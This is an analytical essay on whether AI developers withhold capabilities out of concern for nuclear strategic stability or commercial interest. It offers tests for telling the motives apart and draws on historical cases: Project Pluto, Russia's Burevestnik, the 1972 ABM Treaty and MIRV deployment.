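# Do AI developers withhold capabilities that would upset nuclear deterrence or their own business?

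## What it means to withhold a capability, and how motives can be told apart

An actor withholds a capability when it could build, finish, release or publish something but chooses not to. Governments have withheld weapons, and companies have withheld products. Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep frontier models, the most capable models of their time, from the public. A developer might withhold a system because it would unsettle the balance between nuclear-armed states, for example by helping one of them find another's submarines. It might also do so to protect its income, since a new product earns an established firm less when it displaces profits the firm already makes (economists call this the replacement effect). The motive matters because a developer that withholds a system to protect its revenue will stop doing so once that financial reason is gone.

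It is hard for outsiders to establish whether a firm withheld a capability to protect nuclear deterrence or to protect its own business. A shelved product leaves little public evidence because it never reaches customers, and the memo recording the decision usually stays inside the firm. If the firm does explain its decision, it can present a commercial choice as caution, and few outsiders have the financial records needed to check.

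### Forms of withholding

Suppose a company could develop a model that finds security flaws in other people's software. The company could withhold that capability in at least six ways, ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Form | What the company does | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Not researching | Never finds out whether such a model is possible | Everyone, the company included |
| Not building | Knows how to make the model and does not train it | Everyone, the company included |
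| Building without deploying | Trains and tests the model, then leaves it unused | Everyone, though the company can change its mind overnight |
| Restricted access | Lets selected users run it, such as the people who maintain the software | The public and most rivals |
| Delayed release | Sells it to everyone some months later | The public and rivals, for those months |
| Unpublished findings | Keeps quiet about the flaws that the model found | Everyone the company does not tell |

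The order reflects how much of the capability exists at the end. A company that never did the research has nothing for a rival to steal and nothing to revive, whereas a finished model can go on sale next week. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of dropped AI projects, similarly distinguishes non-development (deciding not to build a proposed system) from abandonment (deciding to stop building or using one). The study found that abandonment often does not last. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. The hiring-software company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening product but kept the product.

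Unpublished findings do not fit the ranking well. A laboratory that keeps a discovery secret may give up only the credit for it, and may be the only one able to use it.

Saying that a company withheld a model is therefore incomplete without saying whether it withheld it from the public, rivals, a government, or itself. A developer's engineers may still make heavy use of a model that nobody can buy (internal deployment). The company has then withheld the model from its customers and competitors while keeping the benefit. Only the forms of withholding at the top of the table also deprive the developer of the capability.

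### Strategic stability and the second strike

Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to build new arms. Officials often use the phrase more loosely. Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) lists usages ranging from this narrow one to the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states and, most broadly, peaceful and harmonious relations in general. The narrow sense is the useful one for judging a particular weapon or model, and New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* describes it as the most common among nuclear specialists.

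Stability in this sense depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that to deter an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it".

In a hypothetical standoff, states A and B each have 100 missiles with three warheads per missile, all kept on submarines that the other side cannot reliably find. If A attacks first and destroys 10 of B's missiles, B still has 90, carrying 270 warheads. B can devastate A in return, so A gains nothing worth having by attacking first.

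If the same missiles are instead in fixed sites whose positions everyone knows, A can aim two warheads at each of B's 100 missiles, using 200 warheads, or 67 missiles. If each arriving warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target and the two shots are independent, the chance that a given missile survives both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. B can expect to have one missile left, while A still has 33. The arsenals are the same size as in the submarine case, but striking first is now an advantage. B can make the same calculation, so each side has a reason to fire merely because the other might.

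Acton traces the theory of that last step to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Schelling claimed only that such fear could turn a severe crisis into a war, not that it starts wars by itself. Wohlstetter's own example was more lopsided than the one above. A commentator had supposed that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were in ten separate, heavily protected shelters, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack would be about one in a million.

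A new capability can therefore upset stability without adding warheads. Anything that reliably located the submarines would move A and B from the safe case towards the dangerous one. Acton also mentions worries about accurate non-nuclear missiles that could hit nuclear forces before launch, and missile defences that could intercept any missiles that survived. The threatened state may respond within hours by putting its forces on alert, or over years by building more of them. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba.

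The superpowers eventually wrote this reasoning into policy. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library), they agreed to seek agreements that would remove incentives for a first strike, put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and favour weapons likely to survive an attack.

But an appeal to stability does not prove that stability is the motive. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the talks that led to the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, argues that each superpower used the concept to legitimate its own objectives, and that the treaty embodied Washington's version of it. States also have aims other than stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts how Schelling, the thinker most closely associated with the idea, advised President Kennedy in 1961 to plan for limited nuclear strikes as signals of resolve in the Berlin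 crisis. A government may want a capability precisely because it is destabilising. If states can use the language of stability to disguise the pursuit of an advantage, companies can presumably use the language of safety in the same way.

### Four tests of motive

Since stated reasons are cheap, four questions about conduct are more useful:

1. Did the actor forgo real value?
2. Was a cheaper explanation available?
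3. Did the actor keep using the thing itself?
4. What happened when a rival obtained it?

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case where an actor had grounds to expect substantial value for itself but held back over downsides that would not directly affect it. The expected value matters because an actor shows no scruple by giving up something worthless, and little by giving up value that would have gone to other people. A company that shelves a model for fear of lawsuits doesn't meet the definition because it is protecting itself, however much the public may benefit.

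Some explanations for withholding a capability rely less on the actor's conscience than others. Perhaps the capability did not work, cost too much, broke a law or duplicated something the actor already had. Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, shows how hard it can be to tell whether such an explanation is the right one. Critics attacked the model for spreading misinformation, and Stanford took it down, but Chappidi and Singh note that the university's spokesperson gave only the cost of maintaining it as a reason. Cost may have been the only reason, or just the easiest one to give in public. Most of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported several kinds of reason for dropping a single project, so a case may well have more than one motive.

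If a developer keeps using a capability it withholds from others, that suggests it does not object to the capability itself. A firm that fears misuse by others and one that wants a private advantage would both do this. Distinguishing the two requires other tests, such as whether the firm gave access to those who could reduce the danger or only to those who could pay.

The most informative evidence about a developer's motives comes when a rival offers the same capability, because the circumstances change while the capability does not. If the developer releases its own version within weeks, its reasons for withholding applied only while nobody else had one. This fits a firm protecting an existing product, which has little left to protect once a competitor arrives, but it also fits a cautious firm that sees no point in withholding what people can get elsewhere. Continuing to withhold the capability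 is harder to explain commercially. This test cannot be applied until there is another way to get an adequate version, and how soon that happens depends largely on the cost of developing one.

Delaying can be rational even for a developer with no commercial interest in waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that nobody can undo once it exists. In the model, people learn about the technology's dangers partly by developing it and partly by letting time pass, and holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the dangers prove serious. A developer who delays for this reason should be using the time to learn about those dangers, so a delay in which nobody tests anything is difficult to describe as caution.

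### What earlier collections of cases found

AI Impacts has investigated three temptations in detail. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. For countries that turned away from nuclear power, it estimates a loss of $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It also estimates a loss of $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives from holding back during the COVID-19 pandemic on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

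Those who could have pursued a valuable technology may not have stood to gain much of its value themselves. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary by the group's researcher Rick Korzekwa, names this as the biggest reason to doubt the cases. Pfizer and Moderna, for example, might have saved many lives with an earlier vaccine without earning much more from it. For geoengineering, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere at $1–10 billion a year and the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion, a small fraction of the global benefit. The gain to an oil company looked marginal.

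These cases are also hard to apply to AI developers because the people who resisted were mostly not the people who stood to gain. Ethics boards impeded challenge trials; AI Impacts observes that such boards take the blame for approving something that goes wrong and get little credit for approving something that goes well. Voters and regulators held back nuclear power, and by limiting the number of plants they also slowed the learning that would have made later plants cheaper. A scientific taboo held back geoengineering. One or two papers on the subject appeared each year before the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 there were more than 50. Opponents then blocked the outdoor experiments that might have shown whether the method was safe, and large countries stayed away because nobody had shown that it was. These cases are good evidence that outsiders can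 hold up a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence about whether a developer will stop voluntarily.

The geoengineering case also looks less settled than it did in 2023. Harvard University gave up its planned stratospheric experiment in 2024, but *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes an Israeli-American start-up that wants governments as customers and a smaller firm that already sends up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits". In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Large-scale use has still not begun, but the apparent refusal may turn out to have been a delay of a few decades.

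Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a wider range of examples, including Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radiological "death dust" weapons that three countries abandoned, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Some projects looked unworkable or redundant, and bureaucratic infighting stopped others. In a few cases, decision-makers seem to have worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure.

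Maas thinks that restraint has been more common than history makes it look. People remember the weapons that states built and mostly forget the proposals that came to nothing. Observers also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could. This is a good reason to be wary of explanations that leave out restraint, since one is nearly always available in hindsight. Even so, Maas does not expect restraint to come easily with AI. Several of the abandoned technologies needed long development with no profitable product along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. These conditions apply to AI weakly or not at all.

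The way cases are selected skews lists like these. AI Impacts looked for resisted temptations, so its collection can show that resistance happens and how it works, but not how often, because nobody counted the temptations people gave in to. The source of the cases also affects which motives appear common. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 projects, 12 that their organisations had dropped and 5 that the respondents thought should have been. Ethical concerns figured in only 3 of these, and development difficulties in 14. The survey is tiny and its respondents volunteered, so the exact proportions mean little, but the gap is about what one would expect if the database includes scandals but misses failed prototypes.

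AI companies' announcements probably bias the public record further. A company that says it is holding back a powerful model also tells customers and investors that it has one. Projects that developers dropped quietly, whether from fear or to save money, will mostly be missing from the record.

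## The nuclear-powered cruise missile cancelled in 1964

On 1 July 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, its programme to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile called SLAM (Supersonic Low-Altitude Missile). The engine had passed a full-power test less than six weeks earlier. Evidence from 1964 suggests that officials cancelled the missile because the United States already had others that could do the job. Later accounts often say that officials found the weapon "too provocative", which would make this a rare case of a state giving up a proven technology for the sake of strategic stability.

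### How the missile would have worked

A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and gets its thrust from the hot gas leaving the back. A ramjet has no compressor, because at around three times the speed of sound (Mach 3) the missile's own motion compresses the incoming air enough. Pluto's engineers replaced the burning fuel with a small nuclear reactor. Air entered at the front, passed through thousands of narrow channels in the hot core, expanded and left through the nozzle. Nuclear fuel releases roughly a million times more energy per kilogram than chemical fuel, according to Walker's *Project Pluto*, so range depended on how long the rest of the missile could survive the heat and radiation. But rockets had to bring the missile up to speed before the engine would work, and the exhaust was radioactive.

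*Vought SLAM (Pluto)* (Parsch, 2003) describes the intended mission. SLAM would cruise at about Mach 4 and an altitude of 10,700 metres, and could circle at a safe distance until it was ordered to attack or abort. Near enemy air defences it would drop to 300 metres and fly in at more than Mach 3, navigating by comparing the ground below with stored radar maps. It would carry between 14 and 26 thermonuclear warheads and eject each one upwards from a hatch to give itself a few seconds to escape the blast. The sonic boom alone would wreck ordinary buildings along the route, and the missile would end its mission by crashing with its reactor on board.

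To test the engine on the ground, engineers had to supply air as hot and fast as it would be at Mach 3. They stored a million pounds of compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well pipe, then forced about a ton of it per second over 14 million heated steel balls and into the reactor, according to a fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where the tests took place. The first reactor, Tory II-A, ran for a few seconds on 14 May 1961. Tory II-C, a full-scale version light enough to fly, ran for five minutes in May 1964 and produced 513 megawatts, equivalent to more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. The programme cost $260 million and ended before any missile had flown.

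### How Congress cut off the money

The fullest account from the time is *Pluto* (Butz, 1964), a magazine article that went to press just before the cancellation. Butz was enthusiastic about the project and blamed its troubles on a quarrel between Congress and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to keep spending about $20 million a year on the technology without committing to build the missile. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had lost patience with this. In April 1964 it cut an $8 million request to $6.5 million and said the programme should end unless the Pentagon decided within a year to test the engine in flight.

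The successful full-power run on 22 May counted against the project. On 11 June the House Appropriations Committee concluded that the engine had proved itself and that further testing was pointless because there was "still no military system or requirement for this powerplant". It left $1 million to store Pluto until someone had a use for it.

Butz reports that the Pentagon expected its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched Polaris missiles to remain invulnerable for a long time. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, generally described improved strategic weapons as unnecessary and wasteful. Representative Melvin Price disputed the claim that the military had no need for Pluto. He complained that the Air Force had told Congress year after year that it wanted a supersonic low-altitude aircraft, whether or not anyone had made this a formal requirement.

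### Where "too provocative" comes from

The claim about provocation appears in *SLAM*, an undated history on a website about Vought, the contractor for the missile's airframe. It attributes the cancellation to the Defense and State Departments, which it says ended the programme as "being too provocative", but it doesn't identify who wrote the quoted words or in what document. Chapman University's *Project Pluto Memorabilia* has nearly the same phrase and names the same two departments, also without citing a document. Parsch lists the Vought website among the main sources for the missile's history but leaves the phrase out. Butz's article doesn't include it either, though Butz wrote too early to quote any statement that accompanied the decision. An official may well have said it, but the accounts that repeat it offer no evidence from 1964.

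The sources also disagree about what it meant. Chapman University's *The End* explains it mainly as a danger to allies, since a missile flying low over Western Europe would have killed people under its path. The Nevada fact sheet mentions this danger too. The Vought history describes a worry that the Soviet Union would feel compelled to build a similar missile, against which the United States would have no defence. Walker gives the same reason and adds that strategists feared upsetting the strategic balance. Only this fear of a Soviet counterpart has much to do with strategic stability, because harm to allies is a reason not to fly the missile over them whatever the Soviet Union does.

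### Which reason would have been enough

Fear of a Soviet counterpart is unlikely to have ended Pluto by itself, because the same objection applied to ICBMs, which nobody could stop in flight and which the United States was buying in large numbers. Butz counted 950 Minuteman missiles in operation or on order. Pluto was not an obvious first-strike weapon either. At its low-level speed of about 2,300 miles per hour, it would have needed more than two hours to cover 5,000 miles, whereas an ICBM reaches another continent in about thirty minutes. That spring, the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, supported more ground tests, and the department was studying flight-test plans that would have cost between $200 million and $500 million. Officials could have objected to deploying the missile while wanting to test it, but they do not seem to have regarded the technology as too dangerous to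 pursue.

The dangers of flight testing were more concrete. Engineers could not fly an unshielded reactor over land, so the likely plan was to fly it over the Pacific and sink it afterwards. Parsch notes that nobody had a satisfactory answer to what would happen if a test missile went out of control. This problem might eventually have stopped the programme, but in June 1964 the Pentagon was still planning test flights, and Butz passed on a report that engineers had cut the radioactive emissions enough to remove the hazard to people on the ground. That report sounds optimistic, but it suggests that safety was still disputed when Congress withdrew the money.

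Whether ICBMs were cheaper is less clear than later accounts suggest. Butz thought each Pluto missile would cost $5 million or less, and that a hundred of them, for under $1 billion, would match the striking power of sixty Polaris submarines. Walker gives an estimate ten times as high, $50 million each for an order of fifty, without warheads. Butz's figure would make Pluto a bargain, but even then it would have been extra spending on something the United States could already do. Parsch also writes that SLAM would not have entered service before 1970.

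This redundancy would have been reason enough to cancel the missile. The House committee said only that the military had no requirement for the engine, and the Pentagon's confidence in its existing missiles would explain that even if no one had worried about Moscow. The United States also gave up little by cancelling. The government kept the engine in storage, and engineers reused the map-reading guidance system in later cruise missiles. Concern about provocation may have made the decision easier, but it is hard to call the cancellation a sacrifice for stability when the country already had a better weapon in service.

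Pluto did have one advantage over ballistic missiles. Butz pointed out that a defence that could stop ICBMs would also threaten every other ballistic design, but Pluto would fly underneath it. No such defence was in place in 1964, so Congress had little reason to pay for that advantage.

### Russia's Burevestnik

In March 2018 Russia unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile of its own, the Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall. Russian publications describe it as a response to American missile defences, and Russian media say work on it began in 2001.

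In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026) conclude that Russia almost certainly did not revive the Pluto engine, although many observers had assumed it did. They measured the missile from official Russian videos, using factory objects of known size, such as a workbench and a fire extinguisher, for scale. They found that it was about 9.5 metres long, with the long wings and blunt body of a subsonic aircraft. A ramjet is so inefficient at subsonic speed that it would need a reactor of more than 50 megawatts, which would not plausibly fit. A nuclear turbojet, which has a compressor, would need only about 4.3 megawatts to cruise, less than a hundredth of what Tory II-C produced. Burevestnik is therefore much slower and smaller than SLAM, although it also heats air with a reactor to achieve enormous range.

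Its development has gone badly. Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020, though US intelligence described at least two of them as partial successes. On 8 August 2019 an explosion near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five scientists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, while they were recovering a test missile. Russia's weather service reported short-lived products of nuclear fission in the plume and later deleted the statement. Hecla and Kemp consider that report and statements from US intelligence strong evidence that the missile had a reactor on board and that an uncontrolled chain reaction caused the explosion.

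Russia kept working on its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik. In *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*, Lewis (2021) used satellite radar images to identify preparations for another launch on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. President Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, but C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reported that many Western experts were sceptical about the missile.

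The evidence for the flight of 21 October 2025 is stronger. Russia said the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, an average of about 930 kilometres per hour, which fits the speed that Hecla and Kemp inferred from its shape. Norwegian officials confirmed a test in that period and said the missile had flown "significantly longer than before", but gave no distance. If the reactor powered the missile, this was the first nuclear-powered flight by any aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026).

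Such a flight leaves a radioactive trail. Hecla and Kemp estimate at least 5 terabecquerels of radioactivity in the air for every megawatt-hour of flight (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second). A 15-hour flight at 4.3 megawatts would therefore produce roughly 320 terabecquerels, not counting any leaks from the fuel. Most of it would be argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity in under two hours. Russia chose to test despite the safety problem that troubled Pluto's planners, which evidently remains.

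Russia's Burevestnik missile still seemed to be in testing in August 2026. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight and record test data, had arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst who works from open sources, told the outlet this might mean Russia was preparing another test.

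### What Burevestnik does to deterrence

Hecla and Kemp find Burevestnik's effect on strategic stability ambiguous. If American defences ever became good enough to stop Russia's other missiles, Burevestnik could help preserve Russia's second-strike capability, which many theorists would consider stabilising. But the target country would not know the missile's route or arrival time, which could increase fear of a surprise attack. In a crisis, Russia might launch it early to protect it from a first strike, and the United States could interpret the launch as a warning to back down or as the start of an attack.

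They do not expect either effect to be large. Russia already has ballistic missiles on land and at sea, and experts do not expect it to lose its ability to retaliate soon. Burevestnik is also slow enough to shoot down if it is detected, and infrared satellites may be able to see its rocket boosters at launch. Hecla told NPR that it was "not a game-changing idea by any stretch of the imagination", and Jeffrey Lewis, who had tracked the earlier tests, called it "kind of useless". Hecla suspects that somebody in Russia's nuclear industry may have persuaded Putin to back the missile, or that it is a step towards nuclear-powered surveillance drones or reactors in space. Hecla and Kemp also see value in it as a "prestige weapon", which frightens an adversary whether or not it is practical. They worry more about peacetime testing than about any change in the nuclear balance, partly because another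 country might shoot down a test missile to protect its own population and start a confrontation.

If Lewis is right, the United States would show little self-denial by declining to build a counterpart now. The American decision in 1964 did not bind Russia, and there was no reason to expect it to, because it rested on American confidence that ballistic missiles would get through. Russia had such missiles too, but worried that American defences might one day stop them, and Butz had thought a missile like Pluto would be worth having in that situation. It is impossible to tell whether cancelling Pluto delayed a Soviet version, since the Soviet Union had ballistic missiles of its own and most nuclear-aircraft projects on both sides had ended by the mid-1970s. The officials who supposedly feared provoking Moscow expected a Soviet missile to follow an American one, but Russia eventually built its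 missile without an American one to copy.

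## Missile defence and the 1972 treaty that limited it

Russia's stated reason for Burevestnik was American missile defence, which a treaty kept very small from 1972 to 2002. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. This is probably the best-known case of states giving up a capability for the sake of strategic stability, and the records support that explanation much better here than for Pluto. But stability was not the only reason. The defences were expensive and fairly easy to defeat, and while limiting them, the two governments went ahead with another weapon at least as destabilising.

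### How a shield can encourage a first strike

Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. If A attacks, B can still answer with 100. That would wreck A's cities, so A has little reason to attack.

Now A gets 90 interceptors that never miss. If B attacks with everything it has, 910 warheads get through, so the shield makes little difference. If A attacks first, B has only 100 warheads left, and ten get through. Ten would still be a catastrophe, but if A's leaders believe that war is coming anyway, they are choosing between ten and 910. B's leaders can make the same calculation, which produces the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

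Real interceptors would miss some targets. But B would probably launch its surviving missiles a few at a time from damaged bases, which would make them easier to stop than a planned attack.

B can also build up its forces, though this takes longer. To land 100 warheads after the same attack, it now needs 190 to survive. If only one in ten survives, B needs an arsenal of 1,900, so A's 90 interceptors would have prompted it to build 900 more warheads. With submarines, B would need fewer extra warheads, since 90 that A could not find would be enough. B could also use decoys. If each of its 100 surviving warheads travels with nine decoys that A cannot tell apart from it, the interceptors face 1,000 objects and destroy nine real warheads on average.

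### The price of an interceptor and the price of a warhead

Strategists use the cost-exchange ratio to compare what a defender must spend with what the attacker must spend to cancel that defence. Suppose an interceptor costs $20 million and hits its target four times out of five. Firing two interceptors at each warhead would stop 96% of them, at $40 million per warhead. If the attacker can add a warhead for $10 million, the defender has to spend $4 for every $1 the attacker spends. If the attacker adds a convincing $1 million decoy instead, the defender has to spend $40 for every $1. The defender spends less than the attacker only if interceptors cost less than $5 million each and the defender's sensors can pick out the decoys.

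Defense Secretary Robert McNamara analysed the real arsenals in a top-secret paper of late 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The proposed defence, Nike-X, would use Spartan interceptors to attack warheads above the atmosphere and Sprint interceptors to attack those that got past Spartan. McNamara compared a lighter version, with Sprints around 25 cities, and a heavier one, with Sprints around 50. The table gives the estimated American deaths, in millions, in a nuclear war in 1976.

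| Scenario | No new defence | Lighter system ($9.9 billion) | Heavier system ($19.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union strikes first, having built nothing in response | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| United States strikes first, Soviet Union having built nothing in response | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Soviet Union strikes first, after adding missiles | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| United States strikes first, after the Soviet Union has added missiles | 80 | 75 | 70 |

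After an American first strike, the heavier system would cut deaths from Soviet retaliation from 80 million to 5 million, which would leave the Soviet Union with very little deterrent. McNamara thought Moscow was virtually certain to respond to the system, and 650 more mobile missiles could bring deaths back up to 70 million. He concluded that the defence would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", although by these estimates it would save 25 million lives if the Soviet Union struck first.

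The cost comparison in the memorandum is less one-sided than this conclusion suggests. If Soviet leaders thought 22 million American deaths were enough to deter Washington, they could offset the defence by spending $1 for every $4 the United States spent. If they thought deterrence required 44 million deaths, the two sides would spend equally, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. Restoring the threat to 70 million would presumably have cost even more. McNamara's case therefore depended more on Soviet determination than on offence being cheap, though he also expected Nike-X to cost 50 to 100% more than estimated, which would have made the ratio more favourable to the attacker.

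McNamara put the argument more simply in a public speech, which Gwertzman (1967) quoted that September in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*. He said that an enemy could defeat any feasible system by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than there were interceptors.

The argument returned in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan wanted to make nuclear missiles obsolete with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars. Reagan's arms-control adviser Paul Nitze set out conditions for deploying such defences in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. As Arms Control Wonk (2010) summarises them, a defence had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding a unit of defence had to cost less than the additional offence needed to overcome it. Time magazine reported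 that Nitze wanted defences to be survivable because vulnerable ones would be tempting targets for a first strike.

Supporters of SDI thought it could meet the cost test. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would be more expensive and less effective than critics claimed. A Soviet source had estimated that the countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as the American system.

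But passing Nitze's test would not make a defence stabilising. If interceptors became much cheaper than warheads, B could not afford enough warheads to restore a secure deterrent, and it might feel even more pressure to fire early in a crisis. To address this, Nitze proposed making the transition jointly with the Soviet Union, alongside deep cuts in offensive weapons. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, the Soviets were arguing at the time that SDI would force them to build more missiles.

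### Sentinel, Safeguard and the treaty

McNamara made the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Gwertzman, Kosygin saw nothing provocative in the defences the Soviet Union was already building around Moscow.

Three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a $5 billion "thin" system, Sentinel, against a future Chinese attack. The 1966 memorandum had recommended a similar system because a light defence was estimated to be able to reduce American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles from 5 million to none. But McNamara conceded that the case for building Sentinel was marginal, and Time's *The ABM* reported that domestic politics mattered at least as much in President Johnson's decision as anything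 abroad.

In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would protect missile silos instead of cities. The Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour. Defending silos affects deterrence differently from defending cities, because it helps a country retaliate without protecting its population from retaliation. In the worst case that McNamara considered, a Soviet attack in 1974 would leave 90 of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles intact, and a light defence would raise that to 280.

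Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept its silo site in North Dakota.

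The North Dakota site began limited operations on 1 April 1975 and reached full strength, with 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints, on 1 October. The House of Representatives moved to close it the next day. Its defensive mission lasted about ten months, until 10 February 1976, as the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *The End of Safeguard* (2024) explains, but the House's move gave rise to a mistaken story that the site operated for only one day. The Army removed the interceptors and kept one of the radars to give warning of attack.

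### Stability, cost and performance

The United States first refused to build a missile defence because of doubts about its performance. In 1959 the Army wanted to spend $13–14 billion on an older system, Nike-Zeus, but President Dwight Eisenhower insisted on testing it first. McNamara later noted that the country would have had to tear out most of it almost before it was working. Nike-X was better, but the 1966 memorandum still listed serious doubts about it. Engineers could not test it against a large attack, decoys might always fool it, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind its radars.

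These doubts do not fully explain why McNamara rejected the heavy system, because the light one he supported used the same technology. A general shortage of money does not fully explain it either. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he said in the 1967 speech that money was not the issue and that the problem was an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's weapons lead the other to build more. This is good evidence that concern about the Soviet response mattered.

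This concern was rather selective, though. A shield that stopped all 25 Chinese missiles would also deprive China of its ability to retaliate, and McNamara counted stopping them as a benefit. He worried about an opponent rich enough to respond. In that case, considering stability and considering value for money led to the same conclusion, because a Soviet build-up would have cancelled most of the benefit of the spending.

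Unlike a unilateral decision, the treaty limited both governments, though their reasons for accepting it may have differed. Its preamble says that limiting defences would help curb the arms race and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Moscow may also have wanted to stop a competition it expected to lose. McNamara thought the Soviet systems were far inferior to Nike-X, and a cap of 100 interceptors per site would make that difference matter much less.

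The closure in North Dakota, by contrast, had little to do with avoiding provocation. The treaty allowed the site, and the Soviet Union kept its own. Gigafact's *Was North Dakota's Nekoma Pyramid ballistic missile defense site shut down* (2025) lists high costs, limited effectiveness and concerns about arms control as Congress's reasons. The treaty limited the site to a hundred interceptors, which could do little against a large attack, so the United States gave up very little by closing it.

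### The multiple-warhead missile

The United States showed no such restraint with the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile send warheads to several different targets. In the earlier example of 100 missiles at known sites, the attacker needed 67 missiles because each carried three warheads. With single-warhead missiles, it would have needed 200 and used up more missiles than it destroyed.

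McNamara understood the danger. In the worst case in the 1966 memorandum, the Soviet Union put six warheads on each of 200 large missiles and improved the accuracy of more than 900 smaller ones, and only 90 Minuteman missiles survived. Yet according to the same memorandum, the United States had already decided to produce Minuteman III, with three independently aimed warheads. McNamara presented this as insurance in case the Soviet Union deployed a full missile defence and MIRVs of its own.

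The ABM Treaty removed much of that justification, since the 100 or 200 interceptors it allowed could not stop thousands of warheads. Both countries kept deploying MIRVs anyway, and in 1990 they were still only agreeing to look for ways to put fewer warheads on each missile. Limits on defences were easier to check than limits on MIRVs, because satellites could photograph the radars but could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. A ban on MIRV flight tests might still have been possible, since McNamara expected to detect Soviet tests about two years before the weapon entered service.

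How well the two weapons worked probably mattered more. Adding warheads was a cheap and reliable way to overwhelm a defence, whereas nobody could show that a heavy defence would work. If destabilising effects had been enough to make the United States hold back, it should have hesitated over both weapons.

### From withdrawal to Golden Dome

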